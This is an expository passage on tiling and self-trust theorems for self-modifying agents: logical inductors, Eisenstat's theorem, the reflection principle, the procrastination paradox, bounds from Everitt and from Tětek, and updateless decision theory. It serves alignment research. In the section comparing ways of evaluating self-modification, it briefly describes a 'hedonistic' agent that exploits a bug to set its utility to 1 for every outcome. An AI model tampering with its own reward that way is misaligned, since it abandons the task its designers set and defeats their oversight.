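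For a single fixed sentence φ, a shorter argument works without using beliefs about the limiting price. The price of φ converges to some number *L*. For any interval with rational endpoints around *L*, the sentence "P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ) lies in this interval" is true from some day on, and Peano arithmetic proves it for each such *n* because checking it is a finite calculation. A logical inductor conditioned on Con(PA) is still a logical inductor, so it learns to believe these theorems. Both sides of the formula therefore tend to *L*. The argument fails if the sentence changes from day to day, as the digit does in the predecessor's case, because the prices then need not approach a single number. For that version, the thread contains only the unchecked sketch, and it leaves Garrabrant's original question open.

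## Extending trust over many future decisions

The theorems above concern a single deferral, from day *n* to day *f(n)*. An agent that acts every day leaves a sequence of choices to its later selves. Suppose it must name the parity of a new digit of π each day. On day *t* it could bind itself to the output of some program B for the coming week, or it could let each day's self answer when the day comes, by which time it may have finished computing the digit. A tiling theorem for this agent has to show that it has no motive to bind itself, for a week or longer.

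Sam Eisenstat found a theorem of this kind for logical inductors. It is asymptotic and covers only a fixed number of days ahead. A forum post presents the theorem, then alters the proof piece by piece to see where a more general version would break.

### Utility as a function of actions

On each day the agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1, so its complete history is an infinite string of 0s and 1s. A utility function U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every such string. U must be computable and continuous. Continuity means that for any ε > 0, a long enough initial stretch of actions fixes the utility to within ε. For example, if a right answer on day *i* earns 2<sup>−i</sup>, then everything from day 11 on is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001.

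U accepts any string, including strings the agent will never produce. A more common approach takes the expected utility conditional on the agent performing those actions, but, as with *self-trust*, dividing by a small probability enlarges the error. If the agent acts out of character on one day in a hundred, a particular run of ten such days has a probability of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. Because U is a function, the agent can replace its action on any past day with one it did not take and calculate what would have happened.

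Continuity makes the obvious form of the theorem worthless. As *t* grows, less and less depends on the remaining actions, so any two ways of continuing have nearly the same utility. "My own choices are asymptotically at least as good as B's" would then be true of every agent, even one that always names the wrong parity. Eisenstat's theorem therefore uses a rescaled utility. Let δ(*t*) be an efficiently computable upper bound on how much the actions from day *t* on can still change U, and let "own" stand for the agent's own choices from day *t* on. The rescaled utility of a continuation *s* is

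V<sub>t</sub>(*s*) = (U(*s*) − U(own) + δ(*t*)) / 2δ(*t*).

This always lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1/2 when *s* is exactly as good as the agent's own choices. In the example, δ(*t*) is 2<sup>−(t−1)</sup>. A continuation that gets day *t* wrong where the agent would have got it right, and matches the agent afterwards, scores 0.25 on day 11 and also on day 1,000, so the loss no longer fades with time. (The formula in the post subtracts the two utilities in the opposite order and changes only today's action in the comparison. Both look like slips, since the first would make the agent choose the worse action, and the induction needs a fixed baseline.)

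By day 1,000 there are 2<sup>999</sup> possible pasts, and the agent's real past may not be efficiently computable, because it depends on the inductor's own prices. A polynomial-time trader might never find the sentences about the past that actually happened, so Eisenstat's version of the inductor also gives every trader the list of actions taken so far.

### The action rule and the starting assumption

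On day *t* the agent compares taking action 0 with taking action 1, where in both cases its own program chooses every action from day *t* + 1 on. It takes action 0 if that option's expected rescaled utility is at least as high, and action 1 otherwise.

The agent can refer to today's action by describing it, as "whatever my program outputs today", or by writing it out, as "0" or "1". The theorem assumes that switching from the description to the written-out action makes no difference in the limit. If the best action has an expected utility of 0.7, then the expected utility of "whatever my program outputs today" must also approach 0.7. This has to hold for the real past and for every past obtained by changing any of the last *c* actions, where *c* is a constant. That makes 2<sup>c</sup> pasts in all, so with *c* = 10 the theorem assumes 1,024 asymptotic equalities. It also assumes that all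 their errors shrink at least as fast as some efficiently computable sequence.

Under these assumptions, for every efficiently computable program B that outputs one action a day,

E<sub>t</sub>(V<sub>t</sub>(own)) ≳<sub>t</sub> E<sub>t</sub>(V<sub>t</sub>(B chooses on days *t* to *t* + *c*, then own)).

So the most that the agent expects to gain by binding itself to B for those days tends to zero or becomes negative.

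### The induction from k days to k + 1

B(*k*) denotes the continuation in which B chooses on days *t* to *t* + *k* and the agent's program chooses on every later day. All expectations below are of the rescaled utility. The proof begins with B(0), in which B chooses only today's action.

1. E<sub>t</sub>(own) is asymptotically equal to the expectation with today's action written out. This is the starting assumption, applied to the real past.
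2. That expectation is at least as high as the one with B's action for today written out, by the action rule.
3. The latter is asymptotically equal to E<sub>t</sub>(B(0)), because B is efficiently computable and the inductor learns that "what B outputs today" and the written-out action are the same.

Now suppose the agent's own choices are asymptotically at least as good as B(*k*), and let *m* = *t* + *k* + 1 be the first day after B's stretch.

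4. E<sub>t</sub>(B(*k*)) is asymptotically equal to E<sub>t</sub>("E<sub>m</sub>(B(*k*))"), by the theorem on expected future expectations.
5. Inside the later expectation, mention the action of day *m* separately, as "whatever my program outputs on day *m*". This changes only the description.
6. Write out B's actions for days *t* to *t* + *k*.
7. Write out the agent's own action for day *m*. This is the starting assumption again, now for a past that contains B's actions.
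8. Replace that action with B's action for day *m*. By the action rule on day *m*, the later expectation can only stay the same or fall.
9. Go back from B's written-out actions to "what B outputs".
10. E<sub>t</sub>("E<sub>m</sub>(B(*k* + 1))") is asymptotically equal to E<sub>t</sub>(B(*k* + 1)), by the same theorem as in step 4.

So B(*k*) is asymptotically at least as good as B(*k* + 1), and the agent's own choices are at least as good as both. In the digit example, suppose that on day 1,000 the agent prefers its own answer for that day to B's, and is deciding whether to let B answer on day 1,001 too. On day 1,001 it will pick whichever answer then looks better. It already expects to agree with that later judgement, so it has no reason to give the choice to B today.

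The rate of convergence matters at steps 5 and 7, which each replace one later expectation with another inside today's expectation. The two later expectations approach each other, but today's agent has computed neither, and it must also *expect* them to be close. The post's proof ensures this with an efficiently computable sequence that tends to zero and always exceeds the gap. If the sequence were 1/*t*, for instance, arithmetic could prove for each *t* that the gap is at most 1/*t* by running the market, so the inductor would learn to believe these statements in a timely manner. For step 7, the starting assumption supplies the bound.

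For step 5, the post's author argues that a bound must exist because, if the gap stayed above 1/*t*, a trader could earn about 1/*t* on each day *t*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The author says this argument has not been checked rigorously, and it fails if the gap is 1/*j*<sup>2</sup> on day 2<sup>j</sup> and zero on all other days. A trader could then make less than $1.65 in total, even with infinitely many trades, yet on day 1,024 the gap is 0.01, about ten times 1/*t*, and the ratio keeps growing. A bound that shrinks more slowly would cover this case, but the argument about profits does not provide one in general.

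For a constant *c*, however, neither step seems to need a rate. For any ε > 0, a gap that tends to zero is below ε on all but finitely many days, and the bound is provable in arithmetic for each day on which it holds. The inductor therefore learns to expect a gap of at most ε, up to an error that tends to zero. Since this is true for every ε, the expected gap tends to zero however slowly the real one does. Only a finite-time version of the theorem would need a rate, and it would need the actual formula.

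### Why the number of days has to stay fixed

The theorem holds for *c* = 7 and for *c* = 1,000. For each ε, every equality has a day after which its error stays below ε. Because there are finitely many equalities, the latest of these days works for all of them. A family of sequences *converges uniformly* if, for each ε, one such day works for all its members. A finite family of convergent sequences always converges uniformly, but an infinite one may not.

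Suppose the agent of day *t* wants to trust itself for the next *t* days, so that *c* grows with *t*. The proof then needs more equalities every day. It needs only those for pasts that B could have produced, not all 2<sup>t</sup>, and the post's author estimates that their number grows polynomially. But there may no longer be a day from which all the equalities are accurate. For example, if the *i*-th equality is accurate only from day 2<sup>i</sup> on and the proof needs one more equality each day, then every day it needs some equalities that are not yet accurate.

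| Day | Equalities needed | Equalities accurate by then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Every equality in this family eventually becomes accurate, but the share that is accurate on the day the agent needs them falls towards zero. The induction goes through the equalities in order, so on day 1,024 it stops after ten steps.

In this example, trust still extends one step further each time the date doubles. More generally, if the theorem's assumptions hold for every constant *c*, then for each program B there is some function *c*(*t*) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that the conclusion holds for *c*(*t*) days ahead. The proof gives no way to find this function, which could stay at 1 for the first trillion days and may not be computable. Guaranteeing trust over the next *t* days, or even the next log *t* days, would require knowing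 how fast the equalities converge, and the logical induction criterion does not determine that.

The post compares this to a swim to a distant island that keeps receding. A swimmer may be confident that anyone who kept swimming would get there, and still stay on land, because she does not fully trust herself at every stroke to go on swimming. "Keep swimming" is an efficiently computable sequence of actions, so it plays the part of B. A swimmer who could bind herself to it would set out and arrive. One who must rely on her own later choices has to trust them over more strokes every day, and the proof does not give her that. She therefore has a motive to replace her own way of choosing, and tiling was supposed to rule out such a motive. (Even if every equality held to within a small error, the errors of many steps could add up, which is a separate difficulty.)

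### Rivals the theorem does not cover

Program B must be a blind list of actions that the predecessor can work out today. In step 6 the agent writes out B's actions, which it cannot do if they depend on the inductor's future prices or on a long calculation about the environment. So the theorem compares the agent's later selves with alternatives such as "odd every day", but not with a rewritten successor that would carry out the calculations in a better order. The agent's own choices are still Vingean, since it need not predict them, but it must predict B completely. This is a severe restriction for self-modification, because the interesting replacements are at least as capable as the agent.

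An agent's memory also limits how far ahead it can trust its later selves. Suppose it keeps an exact record of only its last few actions and represents everything earlier as "whatever my program did". Its trust then extends only about as many days ahead as the record goes back. If it follows B for longer than that, its later self will have forgotten the start of the episode and will assume that its own program chose those actions. The later self is then judging a past that did not happen, and the earlier self, which knows this, cannot simply adopt that judgement.

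The starting assumption is also doubtful for the altered pasts. A logical inductor learns from what it does, so its estimates for actions it rarely or never takes (*off-policy* estimates) can stay wrong indefinitely. Step 7 depends on the agent judging its options well after several days of B's actions, and it may never have seen such days. The problem is worse for a proposal to rewrite the agent's own code, because the agent has no experience of what happens after the rewrite.

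In some environments, the assumption fails even for the real past. For example, an environment might simulate the agent and give it 0 for the action it takes, when it would have given 1 for the other action. The agent learns that "whatever I do" earns 0. It also learns that it cannot predict itself, so it assigns an expected utility of 1/2 to each action when the action is named explicitly. An agent with a different decision procedure would do better, so this agent has a reason to switch to that procedure.

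Defining utility as a function of actions alone also excludes environments that respond to predictions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave an open box containing $1,000. An agent that recalculates past rounds by substituting the other action always finds that taking both boxes would have earned $1,000 more, because U keeps the prediction fixed. It therefore learns to take both, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

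### One step at a time: the probabilistic tiling attempt

Most of these limits come from comparing whole stretches of actions. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a later forum post, compares only one step at a time. Each day, a program outputs an action and the program to run the next day. On day *n*, the agent considers a finite list of pairs, each with an action *x* and a next program π, and chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, conditional on its action that day being *x*. The aim is to show that such a maximizer never strictly prefers a next program other than itself. The proof rests on four assumptions.

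- *Description and action agree.* The expected utility of "whatever I do" equals that of the action the agent actually takes, given that it takes it. The simulating environment above is no longer a problem here, because conditional on either action the agent expects 0.
- *The environment is fair.* Learning that it is about to take an action is not bad news for the agent about what a given sequence of actions will earn. A commenter thought this would follow automatically if utility depends only on actions. The author replied that the environment could contain a fixed predictor of the maximizer and still respond only to actions.
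- *The agent can copy.* By day *n*, it has worked out what each rival program would do that day and which program the rival would run next, and both are among its own options. The post's example is an environment that rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. If another program knows the steps and the agent cannot find out what it would do next, the agent has a reason to turn into that program. If it can find out, it can copy the moves and stay as it is.
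- *Conditional future-trust.* For the relevant sentences φ, E<sub>n−1</sub>(E<sub>n</sub>(U) | φ) = E<sub>n−1</sub>(U | φ).

In words, conditional future-trust means that if the agent supposes φ, its expectation of tomorrow's estimate equals its own estimate today. The post calls this "emphatically false in general", and the digit example shows why. Let φ be "the digit is odd", and let U be 1 if the digit is odd and 0 otherwise. Supposing φ, the agent of day *n* − 1 expects U to be 1. But if the calculation is still running on day *n*, tomorrow's estimate of U will be 0.5 whether φ is true or not, so the left side is 0.5. The equation requires the successor to know whether φ is true. If the calculation finishes by day *n*, the successor will know, and its estimate will be 1 whenever φ is true, so the two sides agree.

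In the proof, φ is the sentence "my action on day *n* − 1 is *x*", and the successor can look up whether it is true. For contradiction, suppose that on day *n* − 1 some rival program, paired with an action *x*, looks strictly better than every option that keeps the maximizer.

1. The agent of day *n* − 1 supposes that it takes *x* and reasons about day *n*. On that day the maximizer can copy the rival's action and next program, so the option it picks has at least as high a conditional expected utility.
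2. Because description and action agree, the maximizer's conditional expected utility equals the day-*n* expected utility of "the maximizer carries on".
3. Fairness removes the condition on the rival's side, and because the agent has worked out what the rival does, it can replace the written-out action with "the rival carries on".
4. So the agent has proved that if it takes *x*, then on day *n* it will value the maximizer at least as highly as the rival.
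5. Conditional future-trust turns this into a statement about today's estimates. Given *x*, the agent of day *n* − 1 values the maximizer at least as highly as the rival, which contradicts the supposition.

If ties are broken in favor of the maximizer, an agent that starts as a maximizer remains one forever. The predecessor never predicts what its successor will do, and the rival may react to the environment as long as the agent can work out the rival's next move in time. The proof also no longer needs induction over ever longer stretches.

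### Doubts about conditional future-trust

The first version of the post described conditional future-trust as plausible for an inductor that, by day *n*, gives φ probability 1 exactly if φ is true. A commenter objected that if φ is true but undecidable, an inductor's probability for φ does not reach 1 even in the limit. The commenter suggested a different equation, E<sub>n−1</sub>(E<sub>n</sub>(U | φ)) = E<sub>n−1</sub>(U | φ), in which the successor also conditions on φ. The author answered that the proof needs the original equation only for φ about the agent's own actions, which the agent can settle. The suggested equation would not help, because the agent assumes φ while it reasons about its successor, so the condition has to be outside the later expectation.

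When the commenter pressed the point, the author agreed that φ must be settled by day *n*. The author then said they were less confident in conditional future-trust for all conditions, and promised to work out where it goes wrong. The thread does not contain that explanation.

Of the theorems in the previous section, *no expected net update under conditionals* comes closest to supplying the missing assumption. If it applied to a weight that is 1 when the agent takes *x* and 0 otherwise, dividing by the weight's expected value would give conditional future-trust up to an error that tends to zero, as long as the probability of *x* does not tend to zero. But the theorem covers only weights that vary continuously with the prices, and this weight jumps from 0 to 1 when one option's expected utility overtakes another's. An agent that randomized between nearly equal options would avoid the jump,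 but step 1 relies on the agent always taking the better option.

Exploration causes a similar conflict. An expectation conditional on "I take *x*" is defined only if *x* has positive probability. According to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a logical inductor's conditional estimates also behave well only if those probabilities shrink slowly enough that their sum over all days is infinite, as it is for 1/*n*. The usual remedy is to make the agent take a random action now and then, but on those days its action is not the best one, and the inequality in step 1 fails.

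The agent cannot search all programs, so the author restricted it to a finite list of programs that surely halt in reasonable time, with more added later. The commenter also pointed out that every program on such a list might be far from optimal. Even if the proof is right, then, it shows only that the agent will not abandon its design for a rival on the list.

The most serious weakness, which the post admits, is that the proof uses exact equalities that a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. The proof shows only that the maximizer is at least as good as any rival, so a rival may be exactly as good, leaving the choice to the tie-breaking rule. In a tie, an estimation error of one in a billion in the rival's favour would be enough to make the agent replace itself. A safety margin would prevent this, but the agent cannot set one without a bound on that day's error. Because the proof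 looks just one step ahead, the post's author hoped that errors would not compound, but did not prove this.

### Later theorems and chains of modifications

No later proof appears to cover a number of days that grows with time. Newer results assume that the chains are short. In the most developed theorem of Demski and colleagues, each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and the new response cannot itself be a self-modification. They expect that this restriction can be relaxed considerably, but they doubt that it can be removed entirely for agents that learn. If a modification changes infinitely many responses or starts an infinite chain of further modifications, the agent won't have observed all of its consequences at any finite time.

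*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript that builds on their theorem, keeps the restriction to one changed response. Under several further assumptions, it argues that the gain an agent expects from any single modification tends to zero on average over time. Part of the argument adds up errors over all pairs of actions the agent might choose. This works because there are only finitely many pairs, so, as with Eisenstat's constant *c*, uniform convergence is not needed as a separate assumption. The manuscript does not extend the result to a growing family of pairs.

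## How small errors at each handover add up

Eisenstat's theorem covers a fixed number of days, so its proof adds up a fixed number of errors. If each error tends to zero, so does the total. An agent that hands over to its next version every day, with no fixed end date, adds a new error each time, so its total error can be large even if each error is tiny.

Suppose an agent finishes calculating its digit on day 1,000 and could collect a payoff of 0.9 by answering at once. Each day *n* that it waits takes 1/*n* off the payoff, and its estimate of tomorrow's payoff is too high by the same 1/*n*. Answering today and leaving the answer to tomorrow's version therefore look equally good, and the agent breaks ties by waiting. No single error is larger than 0.001, but by day 2,000 the agent has lost 1/1,000 + 1/1,001 + … + 1/1,999, or about 0.69, and the answer is worth only about 0.21. By about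 day 2,460 it is worth nothing. If the daily loss and error were 1/*n*² instead, the agent could wait forever and lose only about 0.001 in all.

### When the total stays small

Let e<sub>n</sub> be the most utility that an agent can lose by handing over on day *n*. A chain of handovers then loses at most the sum of e<sub>n</sub> over the handover days. This sum depends on how fast e<sub>n</sub> shrinks and how often the agent hands over.

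| Error on day *n* | Handover every day, days 1,000 to 1,999 | Handover every day from day 1,000 on, forever | Handovers on days 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ln *n* | 137 | infinite | infinite |
| 1/*n* | 0.69 | infinite | 0.002 |
| 1/*n*² | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0000013 |

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so there is no guarantee once the errors add up to more than 1. With errors of 1/ln *n*, the total exceeds 1 within a week of daily handovers. Even if the agent waits twice as long each time, the total exceeds 1 at the tenth handover.

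An agent with an unlimited number of handovers needs the sum of its errors to be finite. Then, for any given ε, there is a day after which the total remaining error is less than ε. The self-trust theorems prove only that the individual errors tend to zero, which is true of all three rows in the table. Whether the sum is finite is also a question for the additive error in the tiling proof of Demski and colleagues. Knowing that the sum is finite would still not be enough for the agent to decide what to do on day 1,000, because it also needs a number for the error still to come.

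The trading argument behind the theorems does not by itself supply the missing condition, that the gaps have a finite sum. When the agent defers only to the next day, a trader can close each round before it opens another, so gaps with an infinite sum would seem to give it unlimited profits. But the trader's profit is the gap minus whatever it loses when it buys back the note, and the price of the note matches the price of φ only up to another error, which tends to zero at an unknown rate. The argument therefore replaces the question about the gaps with the same question about this second error. Rounding alone could make the argument fail, since it can put the inductor's expectation on day *n* off by as much as 1/*n*.

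These sums are worst cases. If errors of size 1/*n* were independent and had random signs, a thousand of them starting on day 1,000 would typically add up to only about 0.02. But an agent that hands over whenever this looks better is more likely to do so when it overestimates its successor. The errors in the handovers it makes are therefore mostly overestimates, and it shouldn't count on them to cancel.

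### Knowing one's own probabilities to within any positive error

If the agent could know its own probabilities exactly, its beliefs about itself would add no error. In 2013 Paul Christiano worked out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász how close a reasoner can come to this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that is true of exactly its own true sentences. Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. Their language contains a symbol P for the probabilities that the reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, including those about P.

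The *reflection principle* they proposed is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

So if the reasoner's probability for φ lies strictly between 0.29 and 0.31, the reasoner is certain that it does. Because *a* and *b* can be arbitrarily close to P(φ), the reasoner knows its own probability to within any positive error. But it may not know the probability exactly. To see why, let G be the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which Yudkowsky used in his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

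1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that it is below 0.3, which is what G states. So P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. The reasoner is then certain of that, and so certain that G is false. So P(G) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. Therefore P(G) is exactly 0.3. If the reasoner were certain of *this*, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

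The reasoner can avoid this problem by being certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, while giving about 30% probability to P(G) being slightly below 0.3.

The 2013 proof that such probabilities exist takes any coherent assignment of probabilities, lists every true statement of the form "*a* < P(φ) < *b*" about it, and collects all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection. The proof gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would count as resolved only once someone had found a computable version and worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, addressed Christiano's question of whether a formula in the language itself could define such a distribution.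 Logical inductors, which are computable, came in 2016.

In the discussion below the announcement, one of the paper's authors called the limit on exact self-knowledge modest, noting that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either. But a commenter found a decision where it seems to matter. Let G now be a sentence that is true exactly if P(G) is below 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1 by the same reasoning as before. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and action B yields 5. A has an expected value of 9, so the agent should take it. But the principle appears to allow an agent to take B. This agent's probability of taking A is 0, but it knows only that this probability is smaller than every positive number. To estimate what A would yield, it divides one such tiny probability by another, and it can conclude that G is more than 50% likely given A,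 which makes A look worse than B. Another commenter, who had run into similar cases, tentatively concluded that the principle is too weak for agents that choose by conditional expected utility.

### Postponing forever

The procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a task to the next, also arises for agents that satisfy the reflection principle. The error at each handover is smaller than any positive number, yet the agents still lose all the available utility. Suppose there is one agent for each day, and each can press a button. The utility is 1 if any agent ever presses it, no matter when, and 0 otherwise. All the agents use the same probabilities P, which satisfy the reflection principle. Each agent presses the button only if its probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Let B<sub>i</sub> be the sentence "the agent of day *i* or a later one presses the button".

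1. Suppose that P(B<sub>i</sub>) is below 1 for some day *i*.
2. B<sub>i+1</sub> implies B<sub>i</sub>, so P(B<sub>i+1</sub>) is below 1 too.
3. By the reflection principle, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(B<sub>i+1</sub>) is below 1.
4. That statement is the condition under which the agent of day *i* presses. So P gives probability 1 to its pressing, and P(B<sub>i</sub>) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

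Hence P(B<sub>i</sub>) = 1 for every day. Every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, so none of them does. This is possible because of the gap in self-knowledge. The agent of day *i* knows that its probability for a later press is above 0.999999, but it need not know that this probability is exactly 1. It can still believe that the probability is slightly below 1, in which case its rule would make it press.

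*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* refers to a proof that Christiano's logic fails in this way, and proves the parallel result for *reflective oracles*, idealized devices that answer questions about the behavior of programs, including programs that consult the same device. The post attributes the failure to infinite buck-passing, not to the size of any error. This kind of loss does not show up in the sum of errors. A press on day 1,000,000 gives the same utility as a press on day 1, so any finite number of postponements loses no utility, and the whole utility of 1 disappears only in the limit. A finite sum of errors therefore protects an endless chain only if actions in the far future matter little. Eisenstat's theorem also requires this continuity.

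The proof-based version is no better. In a write-up from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky described a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only *nonstandard models*. These models contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory can prove that somebody presses the button on some day even if nobody presses it on any day with an ordinary number.

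People disagree about how much the paradox matters. One commenter on the post about oracles observed that the reasoning has an inductive step but no base case, so the button does get pressed in a finite universe, or whenever the first agent has arranged for the chain to end. Another found it hard to take seriously that an agent should answer infinite decision problems correctly. Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to be a continuous function of the actions and then proving that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. The post's author thought this would probably work but was unsure it was the right thing to want. If utility is continuous, then for some number of steps *t*, a wonderful civilization that lasts *t* steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely, and some people would reject that for every *t*.

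The usual way to make utility continuous is to multiply it by a *discount factor* γ < 1 once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, pressing today is worth 1 and pressing tomorrow is worth at most 0.99, so an agent whose estimates are off by less than 0.01 presses today.

### Exactly optimal agents that can rewrite themselves

Discounting also makes it possible to compute the losses of agents that can rewrite themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose action at each step has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other specifies the policy that will choose the next action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, so the discounted sum of its utilities is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99.

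Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of evaluating a self-modification. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. If it plays chess and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 for every outcome, it uses the bug and then has no reason to play well. An *ignorant* agent predicts the future as if its policy would not change, so it is indifferent between modifications and may ruin itself by accident. A *realistic* agent predicts what the new policy would do and judges the result by its present utility function.

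A realistic agent whose first policy is exactly optimal provably makes only harmless modifications, meaning that at every later step the policy then in charge does as well as the original would have done. The model assumes that the agent gives every observation a positive probability. A successor that would act worse than the original policy after some observation therefore has strictly lower expected utility, and an exactly optimal agent does not choose it. The same argument applies to each later choice of successor. The theorem holds only for histories that the agent's own choices lead to, and it assumes that the agent knows which actions will modify it and how.

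An agent that accepts any option within ε of the best can choose the worse of two successors if they differ by no more than ε. The resulting harm can be more than negligible even when the agent is almost optimal.

### Nearly optimal agents

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality in four separate ways. An agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions, or have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong belief about the environment, or a discount factor that is too low. Only the first of these leads to losses that grow exponentially with time.

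Call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if its expected discounted total, seen from the first step, is at most ε below the best possible. Compare the policy in charge at step *t* with the original policy, both judged by their expected discounted utility from step *t* on. Tětek and colleagues proved that the later policy falls short on average by at most

min( ε / γ<sup>t−1</sup> , 1/(1 − γ) ).

A loss of δ from step *t* on is only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ when discounted to step 1. An ε-optimizer can lose at most ε as measured from step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, up to the maximum possible loss. For γ = 0.99, this bound doubles about every 69 steps until it reaches that maximum.

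| Step *t* | Largest average loss from step *t* on, out of a maximum of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 801 | 31 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The bound is nearly exact, because Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes within a factor γ of it. At every step this agent replaces itself with the next policy in a prepared list. The policies earn utility 1 per step up to step 917 and nothing from step 918 on. Discounted to step 1, all the utility available after step 917 is worth less than 0.01, so the first policy loses almost nothing by its own standard. By step 918, however, the agent is performing as badly as possible. This happens sooner with a smaller γ. With γ = 0.9, the bound reaches its maximum, now 10, at step 67.

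The bound limits only the average, and the loss after one particular observation can be much larger. Suppose that at the first step the agent sees a rare signal with probability 0.0001. It could choose a successor that acts perfectly unless the signal appears, and earns nothing forever if it does. With γ = 0.99 this successor loses 99 in the rare case, which is an expected loss of 0.0099, so an ε-optimizer with ε = 0.01 may choose it. (The example in the paper has the rare and the common signal the wrong way round.)

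Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care 1% less about each further step, they have lost at most 0.01, as the definition allows. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add a discount factor because long-term optimization is too hard to compute. In that case, the later losses do matter to the designers. Eisenstat's rescaled utility is meant to address the same difficulty.

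The theorem requires near-optimality only once, of the first policy as seen from the first step. It does not require the successors to be ε-optimizers from their own first steps, and in the constructed example most of them aren't. Suppose instead that every single decision, whichever version of the agent takes it, falls at most ε short of the best available. The losses then add up to at most

ε + εγ + εγ² + … = ε / (1 − γ),

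which is 1.0 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. That is 1% of the maximum, and it is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1. So a predecessor that wants to limit later losses has to establish the bound for its successors' decisions as well as for its own choice of successor.

The other three kinds of error do not grow, though the losses they cause can still be large. An agent that chooses perfectly by slightly wrong standards never picks a successor that is worse by those standards, so by the 2016 theorem self-modification changes nothing for it.

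- *Wrong utility function.* If the agent's utility is off by up to ε at every step, its estimate of any policy is off by up to ε/(1 − γ), or 1.0 in the example. It may overrate one policy and underrate another, so it can lose twice that, or 2.0 out of 100.
- *Wrong belief.* Suppose the agent's probabilities for the next observation are off by at most 0.01 at every step. The guaranteed limit on its loss is then 99.5 out of 100, which is hardly a limit. In one of the paper's constructions, the agent earns 1 per step until the first accident and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other causes an accident with probability 0.02, but the agent believes that both have a probability of 0.01. If it always takes the dangerous one, it can expect only about a third of the maximum.
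- *Wrong discount factor.* Suppose the right factor is 0.999 and the agent uses 0.99. To this agent the next 69 steps matter about as much as all later steps together, so it may prefer a utility of 1 for 69 steps and then nothing to a utility of nothing for 69 steps and then 1 forever. By the right factor this costs it about 867 out of 1,000.

For an agent with all four faults, the bounds add. If the agent can modify itself, one term in the sum is ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup> instead of ε, and the other terms are the same.

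This is a worst-case analysis, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They leave out human operators who might notice a problem and correct the agent. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, and that its errors never exceed a fixed limit, whereas a more realistic model might allow large errors but make them rare. In this model, knowing its own ε and being wary of rewriting itself may not help the agent, because its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits than about the rest of the world would be more reluctant to modify itself.

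## Tiling theorems for expected-utility agents with approximate beliefs

The bounds on nearly optimal agents show how much an agent loses from given errors. They don't establish what an agent must believe about its own later choices to leave its code unchanged. Demski and colleagues studied that question in 2025 for agents that maximize expected utility, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches. According to *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, Demski began working with his two co-authors and two other students only that January, about two months before the date on the paper.

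Their main theorem is exact, with no day *n*, date *N* or error ε, so an agent that satisfies its assumptions has no motive to rewrite itself today. The assumptions are hard to satisfy, especially one that an agent with limited computing time will usually fail to meet exactly.

### Updateless decision theory

The theorem is about agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent responds to an observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Under most decision theories, an agent instead chooses the action that is best given everything it has observed.

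The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it keeps its money. A UDT agent pays, because before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. This matters for tiling because the updating agent, if it could act before the flip, would want to rewrite its later self into one that pays, while the UDT agent would not want to rewrite itself.

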